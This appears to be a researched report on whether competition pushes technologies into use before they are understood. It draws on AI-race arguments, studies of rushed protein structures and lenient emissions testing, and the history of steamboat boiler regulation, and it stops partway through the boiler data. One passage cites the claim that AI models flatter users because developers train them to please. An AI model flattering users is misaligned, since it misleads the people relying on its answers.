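# Does market competition put technologies into use before they are understood? Evidence from earlier technologies and from AI

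## The claim, its rivals, and how past technologies can test it

New technologies often reach the public before anyone can explain how they work or say what harm they will do. Competition is a common explanation. The argument is that a firm that stops to study its product loses the market to a rival that does not, so every firm sells its product before understanding it. If that is right, asking individual firms to be careful will achieve little, and a rule that binds every competitor at once would do more. If it is wrong, such a rule would delay useful products and might bring little benefit.

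This report checks the claim against eight technologies: protein research, steamboat boilers, leaded petrol, medicines, nuclear reactors, airliners, social media and artificial intelligence. They differ in how hard firms competed, who bore the harm and what rules restricted deployment. Deployment here means putting a technology into use outside the developer's own tests, by sale, release or operation.

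### The argument in four steps

1. Being early pays. The first firm to bring out a product earns more than the second.
2. Learning takes time and money. A firm that studies its product before selling it arrives later, or arrives with less to spend on the product itself.
3. Other people bear part of the harm. If the product turns out badly, some of the cost falls on people who did not make the decision to sell it.
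4. Therefore each firm deploys sooner than all would choose if they decided together.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked through each of these steps for AI while all three were at OpenAI, an AI developer. An early firm can patent its inventions or keep them secret, make switching inconvenient for customers, and buy up scarce hardware, data and talent. Firms are in a race when first place is worth more than second, and second more than third. Each firm risks pre-emption, which means losing the reward because a rival finished first. The size of that risk depends on how steeply the rewards fall from one place to the next.

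None of this is guaranteed, because a late firm can copy the leader's research, see what customers buy and wait until regulators have decided. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of going first, and they present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, not as a forecast. The step about time and money also holds only if the resources spent on testing would have sped the firm up more elsewhere. If testing improved a product as quickly as anything else did, the careful firm would win the race.

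In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who makes the decision. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars with a possible brake fault. A driver who hears about weak brakes can refuse to buy the car, but a pedestrian it might hit has no say in the purchase.

In this argument, when one firm cuts its testing and gets ahead, the others cut theirs to catch up. The firms finish in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, but with riskier products. This is a collective action problem, in which each party acts in its own interest and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

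The word "all" in the conclusion could mean all the firms or everyone affected, and the two groups often want different things. A price war, for example, is a collective action problem for firms, but their customers benefit from it. Firms that agreed to slow down might be protecting the public or their profit margins. The claim is clearest where haste leaves both the firms and the public worse off.

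Drug companies do not race each other to the bottom on safety, even though getting to market early is worth so much to them. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make these companies pay for more of the harm they cause. If that is right, competition should produce premature deployment mainly where nothing else enforces a minimum level of safety.

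### Three things that "understanding" can mean

Paracetamol, the common painkiller, illustrates three kinds of understanding and shows that people can have some without the others. *Understanding of mechanism* is knowing why a technology behaves as it does, well enough to predict its behaviour in new conditions. Pharmacologists don't fully have this for paracetamol, because they still disagree about how it relieves pain. They do have *understanding of behaviour*, because trials show how often a given dose relieves a headache. *Understanding of harm* is knowing what a technology does to users, bystanders and society, including slow or widespread effects. For paracetamol, it includes the fact that a large overdose can destroy the liver, which doctors learned from patients who had taken too much.

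Selling a product without knowing exactly how it works is not necessarily reckless. Hardly anyone objects to the sale of paracetamol, for example, though its mechanism is not fully understood. But without that knowledge, people have to rely on tests of behaviour, which cover only the conditions that somebody thought to test. Askell and colleagues describe this problem in neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind most current AI. Nobody can test every possible input, and without knowing why a network responds as it does, people cannot be confident about how it will respond to the untested ones.

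A firm can also benefit from having one kind of understanding and lacking another. Its engineers may know precisely why a product works while nobody has studied how it affects the people living next to the factory.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known account of why people are late to understand a technology's harm. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described a "dilemma of control". When a technology is new, society can change it easily but knows too little about its harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is plain, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive.

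Later writers often cite the dilemma but, according to Genus and Stirling (2018) in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, seldom engage with the rest of his argument. Collingridge thought control was possible. He believed errors were unavoidable, so he asked which technologies make them easy to correct. He advised keeping several options open, preferring many small units to a few large ones, avoiding large fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost, and monitoring technologies even after they are established. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) likewise treats the dilemma as a product of human decisions and institutions, and one that deliberate regulation can address.

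Competition is also part of his account, but for a different reason from the one in the four steps. Genus and Stirling report his view that competition between firms, nations or blocs reduces the number of options and makes those involved think less critically. Competitors all end up refining the same design, which could happen even in a market where no one was in much of a hurry.

Some critics object that Collingridge separated technology from society too sharply. Genus and Stirling add that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain real influence over it. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) makes an objection more relevant here, arguing that the dilemma identifies a problem of timing but does not explain what causes the ignorance. Competition is one possible explanation. On that view, firms partly choose early ignorance because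 learning about a technology takes time.

The dilemma also raises an objection to the claim. If some effects appear only in use, a firm may learn very little by waiting. A side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 has about a one-in-four chance of showing up even once in a trial of 3,000 people. One that takes ten years to develop will not show up in a one-year trial of any size.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two ways of learning about a technology in one model. Learning by doing means scaling the technology up and observing the effects, which risks spreading something dangerous that nobody can withdraw. Learning by waiting means holding the scale fixed while time passes, which delays the benefits. Neither can always replace the other, because some side effects become visible only once a technology is both widespread and old.

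This is a good objection to requiring complete understanding before any use, but it is a much weaker defense of a firm that goes from the laboratory to millions of customers in one step. A firm can instead sell to a few customers, watch what happens, and then sell to more. The claim about competition has to explain why firms so often scale up faster than the evidence comes in.

### Rival explanations

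Perhaps any race causes haste, whether or not a market is involved. The early history of nuclear fission supports this, since there were no customers or prices. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that the first sign of fission came in December 1938. By the following April, the German education ministry was banning uranium exports and holding a secret meeting on military uses, the Japanese government had begun a weapons study, and British physicists were urging their government to secure ore. When the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing their findings, those who wanted the credit refused.

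Yet biologists also compete for credit, and in the mid-1970s they accepted a voluntary halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together from different sources. Official guidelines followed in 1976. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed its own stricter ordinance in February 1977 and later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Rivalry alone evidently does not determine whether people proceed before they understand a technology. Restraint may have been easier in this case because the spin-off companies came after the rules.

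Another rival claim is that a firm without competitors will hide harm as readily as a firm with many. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model supports this in theory. Its single firm still wants to move too fast, because it bears a smaller share of society's losses than of the gains. Suppose a technology is worth +1 to society if it proves good and −1 if it proves bad, and the firm collects the whole gain but bears half the loss. Society should go ahead only if the chance of a good outcome is above one half, but the firm will go ahead if it is above one third.

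After 1945 the United States government held a monopoly on fissionable material, and Issues in Science and Technology describes how officials used nuclear secrecy to silence critics. So careless deployment alone is not evidence against competition. Blaming competition requires showing that firms behaved worse with rivals than they did, or would have done, without them.

Sometimes a technology comes into use before it is understood even with little competition, because buyers are eager and oversight is absent. The polygraph seems to be an example. John Larson, a police officer and physiology student, first tried his polygraph on a real crime in 1921. Journalists loved the "lie detector", and police chiefs hoped it would make their work look scientific. By 1983, a congressional office estimated that employers outside the federal government were running more than a million tests a year for hiring,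 although there was limited evidence that the tests worked.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, narrows the defence that nobody could have known a new technology's risks. A new technology may not carry a new kind of risk. For example, an engine of novel design still burns fuel, and chemists already know a good deal about its exhaust. The defence is stronger where the causal mechanism is new, where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the technology is a broad capability with no fixed use. Even real ignorance can benefit some people. The article cites Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued that when the safe catch in a fishery is uncertain, political pressure pushes the estimate upwards.

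Others blame slow law. Legal scholars call the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change the "pacing problem", and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies the idea to generative AI, many of whose risks became apparent only after wide release. Slow law explains why nobody stopped a firm but not why the firm was in a hurry, so it supplements the claim about competition more easily than it replaces it.

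Writing on the blog Technology Liberation Front in 2018, Adam Thierer accepts that the pacing problem is real but denies that it calls for control in advance. He criticizes the precautionary principle, which demands that developers prove a technology harmless before they may use it, as vague and says its supporters lack workable plans. He argues that societies adapt to new tools and "muddle through". A good deal of history supports this case for permission by default, but it depends on mistakes being survivable. The *UCLA Law Review* article has much the same reservation about pollution control, which let millions of dirty cars onto the road before cleaning them up. It counts this pattern as a success only if the environment can withstand the delay.

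Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, question whether ignorance is the problem at all. An AI assistant for doctors could give each doctor more time with patients, or it could let managers assign one doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four. The outcome depends on market incentives, and studying the software for longer would not change it. Schneier and Sanders want to steer AI through taxes, antitrust law and charges for environmental costs, and they think proposals to pause it address the wrong problem.

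Their distinction between technical and economic problems is less clear than the title suggests. They list AI models' tendency to flatter users as a technical problem, but they also say that developers choose to train for it because it pleases people. The distinction is still useful for interpreting history. A firm that sold a product without knowing about its harm looks the same from outside as one that knew, but only the first deployed the product before understanding it.

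### What to ask of each case

Famous disasters are poor evidence of whether haste makes technologies more dangerous. Suppose that 100 technologies reach the market, 90 in a hurry and 10 after patient study, and that one in ten of each group ends in disaster. Nine of the ten disasters will follow haste, even though the risk was the same for both groups. Anyone who read only the inquiries into those disasters would wrongly conclude that haste had raised the risk.

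Inquiries add a distortion of their own. Investigators search the files of firms whose products killed people and find ignored warnings there, but nobody searches the files of firms whose products turned out fine. Products that a cautious firm delayed or dropped leave even less behind. *Social Control of Technological Risks* corrects the picture a little by counting civil aviation, and more controversially civilian nuclear power, among the successes of risk management. A set of eight chosen technologies cannot show how often competition leads to premature deployment, even with successes among them. It can show whether the mechanism in the four steps was at work, and these questions help to find it:

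- What did anyone know at the time of deployment, and of which kind: mechanism, behaviour or harm? If warnings were already in print, the defence that nobody could have known fails.
- Who could have learned more, and at what cost? A cheap test that nobody ran counts for more than an experiment that nobody could have designed.
- Who gained from speed? The claim about competition needs a rival close enough to matter. A monopolist or a government in the same position points elsewhere.
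- Who bore the harm? Where it fell on the firm or its paying customers, the firm had reasons of its own to take care.
- What finally produced the understanding? It may have come from the firm's own research, from outside scientists, from a regulator's demand for evidence, or simply from years of use. If only use could have supplied it, waiting would have achieved little.

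## Measured effects of competition: protein structures and car emissions tests

Two research teams avoided the bias of disaster inquiries by using large sets of ordinary records, which include both good and bad work. Each team compared people who faced more competition with people who faced less. One studied scientists racing to publish the shapes of proteins, and the other studied garages that test cars for excess pollution. Although nobody in either study was launching a new technology, the results give an idea of how much competition can reduce what people learn, because they stop work too early or report what a customer wants to hear.

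### Deciding when to stop work

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, start from a model of two scientists who independently have the same idea. Each decides how much to invest in starting the project, and investing more makes a start more likely. A scientist who gets started then chooses a maturation period, the time spent working before publishing. More time improves the quality of the work, though each extra month adds less than the one before. It also raises the risk that the other scientist publishes first and gets the larger share of the credit. Neither can see the other's progress, so neither can relax after pulling ahead. A firm or an AI developer deciding when to release a product faces a similar choice.

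In the model, scientists publish sooner when the winner gets much more of the credit than the runner-up, when rivals tend to start at about the same time, and when a rival is more likely to exist. A project's potential, meaning how much the result would be worth if the work were perfect, has no direct effect on timing. It raises the reward for careful and hasty work by the same proportion, so a scientist with no rivals would spend as long on a minor protein as on an important one. But scientists invest more in starting important projects, which makes a rival more likely. In the model, they therefore spend less time on more important projects and produce lower-quality work.

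A simpler example gives a feel for the numbers. It is an illustration and not Hill and Stein's own model. Suppose that the quality of a project after m years is 1 − e^(−m), which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. A scientist whose rival publishes first gets nothing. Let k be the sum of two rates. One is the discount rate, at which a reward loses value with delay. The other is the hazard rate of pre-emption, which is the chance per year that a rival publishes, given that none has done so yet. The scientist then chooses m to maximize

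e^(−km) × (1 − e^(−m)).

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the proportional growth rate of quality exceeds k. The two rates are equal at m = ln(1 + 1/k), where quality is 1/(1 + k).

If the discount rate and the hazard rate are both 0.05, then k is 0.1, and the best plan is to work for 2.40 years and reach a quality of 0.91. If more rivals enter and the hazard rate rises to 0.45, then k is 0.5, the best time falls to 1.10 years and quality falls to 0.67. The scientist gives up about a quarter of the quality, and the chance of losing the race still rises from 11% to 39%. Hurrying is nevertheless the sensible response to the rivals, since working for the original 2.40 years would have raised the chance of losing to 66%.

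### Rushed protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists need to know the shape to understand what the protein does. This is understanding of mechanism, in the sense used for paracetamol, and it helps chemists design drugs. To find the shape, structural biologists usually grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and adjust a model of the atoms until it fits the resulting pattern. Growing better crystals and refining the model further make the answer more accurate, but they take time.

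Scientists upload their results to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971. Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 structures from it, each the first of its kind. They needed to measure four things:

- *Quality.* They combined three technical scores: how fine a detail the X-ray data can show, how well the model fits data that the scientist set aside while building it, and how much of the chain bends at implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so scientists cannot inflate them.
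- *Potential.* They predicted how many citations each structure's paper would receive in its first three years, using only facts available before anyone had solved the structure, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction is rough, explaining about 18% of the variation in citation rank.
- *Competition.* They counted a race whenever a second team had already uploaded the same or a very similar protein by the time the first team's structure became public.
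- *Speed.* They measured the time from the X-ray experiment to the upload. This leaves out the growing of the crystal, often the slowest stage, so they treat their results on speed with more caution.

They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with structures at the 10th. About 6% of the low-potential structures were in a race, and the share was about 4 percentage points higher for the high-potential ones. Scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years. The quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly the distance from the middle of a ranking to the edge of the bottom quarter. The quality gap remained, though somewhat smaller, among projects led by the same person, which suggests that careless scientists choosing high-potential projects does not fully explain it.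 The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant in that comparison.

Because important proteins might also be harder to solve, Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each protein, which is a good predictor of difficulty. The quality gap shrank by only about a tenth. They also made a more informative comparison with structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose task was to solve a wide variety of proteins for other scientists to use. These groups cared less about being first, and only 19% of their structures ever appeared in a journal article, compared with 83% for other laboratories.

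For proteins of low potential, the ordinary laboratories and the publicly funded groups did work of similar quality, but the ordinary laboratories fell behind as potential rose. From this growing gap, Hill and Stein attribute 0.4 of the 0.7 standard deviations to competition. The publicly funded groups' own work also got somewhat worse as potential rose, perhaps because important proteins are harder, or perhaps because these groups also cared a little about being first, in which case 0.4 is an underestimate.

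The publicly funded groups uploaded their structures more than a year sooner on average than ordinary laboratories, largely because they seldom stopped to write a paper. So a fast upload was not in itself a sign of poor work. But when more was at stake, ordinary laboratories spent less time on a project, while the publicly funded groups spent slightly more. This comparison assumes that a difficult protein hampered both kinds of team equally, which could be wrong because the publicly funded groups were also larger and organized differently.

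Hill and Stein avoided this assumption in a survey experiment by randomly assigning the threat of competition. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with some preliminary results. Those who read that a rival was probably working on the same thing said they would finish in 11 months, and those who read that a rival was unlikely said 17. The threat of a rival reduced planned quality checks by only 3.4% overall, and by 5–10% for the most substantial ones, such as repeating the main experiment. Respondents may not behave as they say they would, and only about one in ten of the scientists contacted completed the survey. Still, when Hill and Stein put the same questions to thousands of researchers in other sciences, the threat of a rival shortened planned projects in every field.

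### The cost of haste, and the fear behind it

A rough structure may be enough to show what a protein does, but drug designers need a more detailed one. By one published rule of thumb, about 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures were not detailed enough for drug design.

Other scientists later made better versions of these structures. Hill and Stein estimate that the later versions closed about three quarters of the gap in quality between the originals and what publicly funded groups would have produced. But improving a structure usually means growing a new crystal and starting again. If a hasty team stops after six months and a second team then spends the full year that careful work needs, the better structure has taken a year and a half of work in total. Assuming each structure costs $120,000, Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $2.3–6.6 billion since 1971, or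 $1.5–8.8 billion when they allow for uncertainty about the cost per structure. These figures do not subtract any benefit from having a rough structure several months earlier.

These scientists were competing for credit rather than profit, so the case supports the view that rivalry can cause haste without any market. It also fits the argument about externalities, because the scientists who hurried collected the credit and left the repairs to later teams and their funders. It does not show that firms behave the same way, since a firm may have to compensate the people it harms, while a careless structural biologist hardly ever does. On the other hand, the archive runs the same quality checks on every structure, so other scientists can tell which ones need redoing, whereas buyers of a new product seldom have comparable checks to rely on.

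The race was also less harsh than the one in the simplified example, where the loser gets nothing. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) examined 1,611 races in the same archive in which both teams had finished their work before either result became public. The losing team's paper received 21% fewer citations than the winner's, or 44% of the two papers' total. About 85% of the losing projects still got published.

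Scientists think the danger is much greater than this. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 of them, who estimated a 27% chance that a rival would overtake them between submission and publication. The archive's records suggest 3%. They also expected the loser to receive 59% fewer citations. In the simplified example, scientists with these beliefs would act on too high a value of k and stop too soon even for their own interests.

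The fear has some basis. The 3% covers only the last stage of a project, and after scientists lost a race, citations to their later work also fell by 20%. But if scientists rush partly because of exaggerated beliefs about rivals, better information could reduce the haste without a rule. Some journals have tried to reduce the penalty for losing by agreeing to consider a paper for a limited period after a rival has published the same result.

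### Lenient emissions tests

Competition affected knowledge differently in the market for vehicle emissions tests. New York State requires cars to pass a test of their pollution controls, which licensed private garages carry out. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere at the time of the study, so garages can attract customers by passing their cars but not by charging less. Most of these garages also do repairs, and a loyal customer can be worth thousands of dollars a year. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

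In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. For each garage, they counted the rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. They tested whether cars of the same make, model, age and mileage were more likely to pass at garages with more rivals nearby, after allowing for differences between neighbourhoods.

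Garages with more rivals nearby were slightly more lenient. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by an average of 0.089 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this means that a little over one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first rival seems to have had about three times the average effect, and leniency continued to rise until a garage had five or six rivals nearby.

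Garages that are close together might have high pass rates for innocent reasons, or might simply teach each other tricks. Bennett and colleagues looked for patterns that would point to competition for customers:

- Some 442 garages belonged to organizations such as city governments, universities and power companies, and tested only their owners' vehicles. They had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.
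- Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages, and competition had no clear effect on whether their cars passed.
- Garages in their first year of testing had few regular customers and often closed within months. Their pass rates rose much more steeply with each extra rival than those of established garages.

Garages appear to have passed these cars by erasing fault codes just before the test, which reads the codes from a car's onboard computer. Erasing the codes also clears a group of indicators, which stay unset until the computer has checked the car again. The rules allowed two unset indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so the older cars were easier to pass dishonestly. Each additional rival raised the pass rate for the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the rate for newer ones. Better repairs or more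 attentive service would not explain that difference.

Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more of the 28 million tests would have been failures if no garage had had a rival within 0.2 miles. They suggest that the extra pollution could equal that of a million additional cars. The pollution figure is less certain because it assumes that each wrongly passed car was among the dirtiest 1% on the road, although about 7% of cars failed. They also warn that their results may not be causal, because garages choose where to open and may choose places that differ in ways not recorded in the data.

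A mechanic who erased a fault code knew about the fault, so these garages were not deploying something they did not understand. The state had set up the test to find out which cars were polluting, and competition made that information less reliable because the people paying for the test wanted a pass while other people breathed the exhaust. More competition may well help where customers want something that also benefits others. Bennett and colleagues cite research in which car dealers and supermarkets facing more competition kept more goods in stock. The garages were also unusual in that they could not compete on price, and leniency might matter less in a market where they could.

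The leniency persisted even though the state was looking for it. In 2010 officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, revoked 66 garages' licences and suspended 109 more. Bennett and colleagues recommend closer monitoring where competition is strongest, and raise the possibility that having fewer testers with higher prices might be better if those testers were more honest. The difference between older and newer cars suggests that stricter test rules could be a cheaper remedy. Garages had just as many rivals when they tested newer cars, but the stricter limit on unset indicators left them less room to cheat.

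## Steamboat boilers in the United States

The engineers who ran American steamboats in the 1820s and 1830s understood their machines much less well than the New York mechanics, who knew which cars were faulty. The engineers knew that boilers exploded, often when the water was low, but could not explain why. Owners nevertheless put hundreds of these boats to work on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries, which Americans called the western rivers.

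### How a boiler works and fails

A boiler is a closed iron vessel of water with a fire under it. The steam presses on the walls and flows through a pipe to a cylinder, where it pushes a piston. On a western steamboat, hot gases from the fire also passed through flues, large tubes that ran through the water. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes a typical boat as having up to seven boilers side by side. Each boiler was about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with walls of quarter-inch wrought iron.

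The stress in the wall of a cylinder is

pressure × diameter ÷ (2 × thickness).

At a steam pressure of 110 pounds per square inch, the iron in such a boiler had to withstand a pull of 9,240 pounds per square inch. At a steam pressure of 200 pounds, the pull was 16,800. Sound wrought iron breaks at roughly 50,000 pounds per square inch, so a new boiler seemed to have strength to spare, but rivet holes, rust and bad iron reduced that margin. Red-hot iron also loses most of its strength.

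A steamboat's boilers held hundreds of gallons of water under pressure, which kept it liquid well above its usual boiling point. When a boiler burst, the pressure dropped and part of the water turned to steam at once, causing much of the damage. In *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, Bernhardt (2008) compares the energy in one cubic foot of this water, at 60 to 70 pounds of pressure, to that of a pound of gunpowder.

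Low water was especially dangerous. The water covered the flues by only about an inch, compared with 14 inches in a locomotive. The pump that refilled the boilers ran off the main engine, so it stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning at landings anyway, because raising steam again took time. If passengers crowded to one side, the boat leaned and water drained out of the higher boilers. The bare flues overheated and weakened. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. The remedy was a separate pump, nicknamed the "doctor", which worked even when the boat was stopped, but it came into wide use only in the years just before 1852.

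### Why owners chose high pressure

Eastern steamboats mostly used heavy engines that ran at 4 to 8 pounds of pressure. Western engines started at 50 to 125 pounds and passed 200 by the mid-1850s. A high-pressure engine was light enough for shallow rivers and powerful enough for swift currents. It was also cheap and easy to repair, which mattered where money and skilled mechanics were scarce. It burned a lot of fuel, but wood was plentiful.

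Competition was therefore only part of the reason for high pressure. Power could also prevent accidents, since a boat too weak for the current might hit rocks or another vessel. Bernhardt writes that many more passengers drowned in such collisions than died in explosions. Engineers who needed a burst of power raised the pressure and disabled safety valves that would have limited it.

Still, speed brought in customers. The *Moselle*, which blew up near Cincinnati in 1838, was reputed to be the fastest boat on the river. According to White's *Blood and Steam* (2019), a rival had recently come close to matching her speed, and her captain wanted to protect her reputation. Bored passengers often urged captains to race. But Langlois and colleagues call racing a debatable cause of explosions, and the habit of keeping up steam at landings to save a few minutes may have done more harm.

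It is hard to tell how much safer a monopoly would have been. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* links the rise in explosions to *Gibbons v. Ogden*, the 1824 Supreme Court decision that broke a steamboat monopoly in New York. But more boats would have meant more explosions even if each boat was as safe as before. White also reports that the same company's monopoly on the Mississippi had collapsed about seven years before the decision.

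Owners risked losing their boats in an explosion, but in 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce rejected the argument that this risk was enough to protect the public. The committee observed that owners generally did business through agents, who had less at stake and might treat high profits as the best proof of good management. Insurance reduced the owner's risk "without abating that of the public". Boats in the early period also lasted only about two years on average, so owners had less to lose.

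Even people who had chosen another boat were at risk. When the *Knoxville* exploded at New Orleans in December 1850, one of its boilers flew through the cabin of a neighbouring steamer and landed in the ladies' cabin of the steamer beyond it.

### What people knew, and the Franklin Institute experiments

The theory of heat engines came long after the engines. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712 and James Watt patented his improvements in 1769, but Sadi Carnot did not publish the first general theory until 1824, and physicists set out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. That theory mainly explains how much work an engine can get from heat, and engineers could not have used it to predict when a riveted plate would tear.

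The basic danger was known by 1805, when Oliver Evans, who developed the American high-pressure engine, wrote that confined steam would burst any vessel if it got hot enough. In the same passage, reproduced by The Hopkin Thomas Project, he concluded that builders only had to make boilers strong in proportion to the power they wanted. But nobody knew how strong that was, or why boilers sometimes burst when gauge readings were normal.

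The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat happened aboard the *Washington* on the Ohio River in June 1816. The *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour in 1824, killing 13 people, and a proposal in Congress to restrict high-pressure engines failed. The *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis in February 1830, killing perhaps 60 people.

That year the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, formed a committee to investigate. The committee could not afford experiments and planned to send out questionnaires instead. Samuel Ingham, the Treasury secretary, then offered to pay for experiments, and the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache drew up a list of tests that he expected to cost about $1,500 in total. Historians regard this funding as the first federal grant for scientific research.

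Bache's team built a small glass boiler, through which they could watch the water, and a larger iron one. They tested several popular beliefs:

- *Explosive gas.* Some engineers thought that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. The team concluded that this did not happen.
- *Flashing.* Others thought that water thrown into overheated steam turned to steam so fast that it burst the boiler. The team found that the pressure fell, and that adding more water made it fall further.
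- *Sudden pressure.* Western boatmen believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. In a quarry outside Philadelphia, the team raised the pressure in test boilers slowly until they blew up.
- *Fusible metal.* French law required boilers to have plugs of an alloy that would melt if the boiler got too hot, to release steam or set off an alarm. The team found that steam pressure squeezed some of the ingredients out of the alloy, making it unreliable. Bache's solution was to shield the alloy inside a metal tube.

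A second team, under Walter Johnson, built a machine to measure how heat changed the strength of iron and copper. The institute reported its results to Congress in 1836 and 1837.

These experiments were cheap. Bache estimated that they would cost $1,500, which was 1.5% of the price of the *Great Western*, a new lake steamer that burned in 1839. Yet in the 14 years between the *Washington* explosion and Ingham's offer, no owner seems to have paid for anything similar. Owners held back because the results would have helped every rival as much as the owner who paid for them. Haste does not fully explain their reluctance, because an owner could have paid for experiments without keeping any boat in port. Competition can therefore discourage research even when the research delays nobody. Owners also gave little help when others offered to do the work, and many refused to answer questions from the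 investigators Ingham sent to the ports.

The findings spread slowly because the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report. In 1840 the Senate committee still blamed explosions partly on spray that turned instantly to steam in an overheated boiler, an explanation the institute had disproved. The commissioner of patents finally issued long extracts in 1849, in a report with a print run of 10,000. Even then, not everyone wanted to read about the subject. On the day the *Knoxville* blew up, a boy offered its engineer a pamphlet on boiler explosions. According to the captain of a nearby boat, the engineer replied that he understood his business and had no use for such books.

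### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

The *Moselle* exploded on 25 April 1838. Estimates of the death toll range from 81 to 151. The Senate had already passed a steamboat bill that January, and the disaster persuaded the House to act. The resulting *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law in July.

The Act required each boiler to be inspected every six months but did not specify how inspectors should test it. The owner paid the inspector five dollars, which gave inspectors a reason to be lenient, as garages in New York had. The Senate committee found that some inspectors issued certificates without going on board. The Act also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could prove otherwise, but victims seldom sued, partly because many owners had little money to pay them.

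One of its safety rules, which required crews to open the safety valve whenever a boat stopped, may even have been dangerous. The Senate committee warned that if the pump was not running, opening the valve would make the water boil away faster and expose the flues.

In 1852, Congress passed a much more detailed law for passenger steamboats. Nine supervising inspectors, on federal salaries, oversaw local boards that licensed pilots and engineers. Makers had to stamp boiler plates with their name and the quality of the iron. Boats needed pumps that could supply water at any time, and anyone who tampered with a safety valve risked up to 18 months in prison. However, a letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* pointed out that the law exempted ferries and tugs, although their boilers were just as dangerous.

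Inspectors also had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working limit. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split without a violent explosion. The test showed inspectors how a particular boiler behaved under pressure, without requiring a theory of why boilers fail. It could not show what would happen if the flues later ran dry.

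The working pressure limit for a standard new boiler was 110 pounds per square inch. Bernhardt found that boats usually ran at 175 to 200 pounds, and that inspectors were satisfied if they could hold them to 170. If the law made travel safer, the tests, pumps and licences probably contributed more than the pressure limit.

### The Evans safety guard

The new law also required fusible metal in high-pressure boilers. The Treasury, which ran the inspection service, took this as a reason to promote the Evans Patent Safety Guard. Cadwallader Evans, Oliver's son, had perfected the device in 1850, building on the same idea as Bache's shielded alloy. When the boiler overheated, the alloy melted and the guard warned the engineer.

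By 1855 the Treasury had put guards on hundreds of boats. Many engineers hated them and called them "humbug". They had selfish reasons to object, since the guard took away some of their control and could interfere when they wanted extra power. But the guard also seems to have worked badly. A government chemist, James Booth, began experimenting with the alloy only in 1854 and was still working on its production several years later. The engineers began resisting openly in 1859, and inspectors quietly abandoned the guard in the early 1860s.

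Bache's experiments had explained why unprotected alloys failed, but not how often a guard would work on a real boat, in muddy water and with an impatient crew. So a government department with no competitors put a device into wide use before understanding how it behaved.

### Was the market already making boilers safer?

The historian John G. Burke gave an influential account of these events in 1966. He argued that the unregulated market failed, and that thousands of people died before public anger and scientific evidence overcame the belief that owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe.

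Langlois and colleagues checked this against estimates of the person-miles travelled on the western rivers. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile. The table averages their yearly figures.

| Years | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–31 | 4.8 | 34 |
| 1832–38 | 2.1 | 23 |
| 1839–45 | 1.0 | 8 |
| 1846–52 | 0.8 | 10 |
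| 1853–60 | 0.2 | 3 |

The first row may be somewhat too high, because the traffic estimate for 1830 repeats the one for 1828. Even so, travel clearly became safer well before 1852. People at the time could easily have thought the opposite, because by these figures deaths from explosions rose from about 30 in 1825 to about 240 in 1852, while traffic grew about fortyfold.

Langlois and colleagues then looked for further improvement after each law, allowing for the general trend, the age of the boats and crowding. They found no significant effect from the 1838 law, but after the 1852 law, explosions per person-mile were about 65% lower than these factors would predict. In 1853 the rate was 77% below a projection from earlier years, and by 1860 the gap had narrowed to 42%.

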